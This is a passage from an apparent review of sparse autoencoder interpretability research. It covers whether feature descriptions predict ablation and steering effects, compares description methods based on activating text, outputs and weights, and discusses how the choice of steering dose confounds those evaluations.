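### The same feature can have different effects

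A single description of a feature's effect assumes that the effect is roughly the same in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They ablated a feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed in each. They then compared the directions of these changes, which would be identical if ablation always raised and lowered the same tokens' logits in the same proportions.

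Some of the features came from a search for features that control which country the model assigns to a city. Others were active in nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying an invented rule, or translating.

| Pattern of effects across contexts | Factual features | Copying, rules and translation |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| One line, but opposite directions in different contexts | 14 | 0 |
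| A few separate directions | 12 | 0 |
| Variation in a few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| No clear pattern | 8,549 | 233 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only 0.2% of the factual features had one consistent effect. For 14 others, ablation moved the logits in opposite directions in different contexts, so steering them by a fixed amount might help with one prompt and do harm with another. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect, but they didn't themselves compare the effects with each feature's description.

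A feature can matter a great deal to a task without raising the same logits every time. In one task, the model had to find a label given earlier in the prompt. Ablating nine features together reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps to copy *apple* in one prompt and *car* in another has to raise different logits in each. "Helps to copy a word" may be an excellent description of such a feature, but we can't predict from it alone which word steering would produce.

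The test is strict because it compares changes over the whole vocabulary. Two ablations could both make *France* less likely and still count as different if they affected thousands of irrelevant tokens differently. So most of these features don't have one fixed effect on all logits, but they could still have a consistent effect on the few tokens that a description mentions.

Other features have hardly any effect on their own. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* suppressed eight features in an aircraft classifier, one at a time, across the entire image. The predicted class never changed, though the evidence for it sometimes fell slightly. Each feature's visual pattern may be easy to describe, but several features together probably decide the class.

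### Descriptions based on outputs or weights

If the aim is to predict effects, one can describe the effects directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for a description:

- **Activating text:** mainly the feature's top-activating examples.
- **Vocabulary projection:** the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses most when multiplied by the output matrix. This requires no text at all.
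- **Token change:** the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is clamped to a high value on 32 short, random passages.

Each description was tested on inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature, based on the description, and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one generated while steering the feature and two while steering random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

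Descriptions from activating text usually did best on the input test and worse on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30% between methods. Combining all three kinds of evidence worked best overall, and for Gemma 2 it improved on the best single method by 6–10% on both tests. For example, one feature is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, while amplifying it promotes the idea of war. The two descriptions together suggest phrases such as *trade war* and *bidding war*, which neither would suggest alone.

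Both tests are fairly easy to pass. A vague description can beat two random features, and one sentence with a very high activation can raise the average for all five. The results are better evidence that the descriptions differ than that any of them is complete.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the weights. They calculate two scores for every token:

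$$\text{input scores} = W_E\,w_i, \qquad \text{output scores} = W_U\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

$W_E$ contains the input vector for each token, and $W_U$ converts the model's final vector into logits. The input scores measure how closely each token matches the feature's encoder weights $w_i$, and the output scores measure how much the feature's direction $d_i$ promotes each token. A feature counts as having a clear meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if the scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

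About a quarter of Gemma 2's features passed on the output side. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last, while the share that passed on the input side fell. The exact shares depend on Liu and Deng's cutoffs. For features without clear tokens, they also calculate how the feature's direction changes attention in the next layer, since a feature can influence attention without promoting any particular word.

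To check the output scores, they ablated 100 features per layer in two models and measured the change in the logit of each feature's best token. The median change was 0.8–7.1, compared with 0.02–0.13 for features of matched size without clear tokens. But they ran each ablation on the prompt that activated the feature most strongly, so the only evidence that the descriptions are correct comes from top examples, even though the descriptions themselves don't use them. The comparison also ignores whether the logit rose or fell.

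### Could the doses be to blame?

These studies treated dose very differently:

| Study | Doses tested | How the researchers set the dose |
|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* | 14 multiples of the feature's maximum | Best on five instructions, for each concept |
| Arad and colleagues | Several for steering, one for the output score | Best balance of concept words and fluency |
| Wang and colleagues | Six for steering, one for confidence | Best on five instructions |
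| *Steering LLMs?* | 20 clamp values, from 100 to 575 | Cross-validation on 20 instructions, for each feature |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Four | Equal change in next-token probabilities |
| Hoang and colleagues | Ablation only | Whatever activation the context produced |
| Liu and Deng | Ablation only | The feature's strongest prompt |

*Steering LLMs?* criticises *AxBench* for using one strength for all features, but *AxBench* reports that the researchers chose a strength for each concept. They may still have chosen poorly, because they based each choice on five instructions. Each answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six scored above 0. At a strength where one answer in six succeeds, all five test answers would fail 40% of the time, so the researchers could easily have passed over the best strength for a feature with a modest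 effect. This would affect SAE features more than methods that usually succeed, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap with prompting.

Selecting features at one dose also favours those that happen to suit that dose. A feature that needs twice the dose will seem to have no effect, and one that works at a tenth of it may already produce gibberish. This bias could account for part of the improvement that Arad and Wang and their colleagues found.

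*Look Before You Steer* shows that you can partly predict the steering dose a feature needs before running the model, based on how closely its direction resembles those of its neighbours in the dictionary. In deep layers, the required dose exceeded the tested range, so a feature there could look useless only because the dose was too small.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because it avoids the choice of steering strength. But the size of an ablation still depends on how much activation it removes. In Hoang and colleagues' experiment, this amount varied between contexts along with everything else, so it might account for some of the differences in direction. Subtracting the same small amount of activation in every context would show how much it accounts for.

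Guo and colleagues' results suggest that predictions of steering effects are more accurate within a feature's natural activation range than beyond it. The gradient predicted the effect of small steps almost exactly. For steps equal to a feature's maximum activation, it still predicted the right sign for nearly every feature. For steps five times that size, its error was more than half the size of the predicted effect for most features.

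### Telling a wrong description from a wrong dose

An experiment that separated the two would have to vary both at once. For each feature, it would need:

1. Descriptions from top examples, from the whole range and from outputs, plus another feature's description as a control. The output-based description should come from different prompts than the test.
2. Doses from zero to the feature's natural maximum and on to the point where the text breaks down, with several completions per prompt.
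3. A measure of how far the next-token probabilities have moved at each dose, so that a dose with no effect can't count against a description.
4. A judge who matches the text at each dose to one of the descriptions without knowing their source, and who can answer "none".
5. Some prompts in which the feature is naturally active and some in which it isn't.

The possible results would point to different faults:

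| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The description fits at some doses, but not at the one used before | The earlier dose was wrong |
| The whole-range description fits, but the one from top examples doesn't | The description was too narrow |
| The output changes consistently, but only the output-based description fits | The other descriptions gave causes, not effects |
| The output changes differently in each prompt at the same dose | The feature has no single effect to describe |
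| Nothing changes until the text breaks down | The feature has no usable effect alone |

The *primary* feature would probably fall in the third row, since it promotes *school* at a high dose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' procedure already has much of what this needs. They steered each feature at four doses, matched by how much the next-token probabilities changed, but gave the judge all 12 texts together. Judging each dose separately would show whether a description that failed overall had fitted at one of them.
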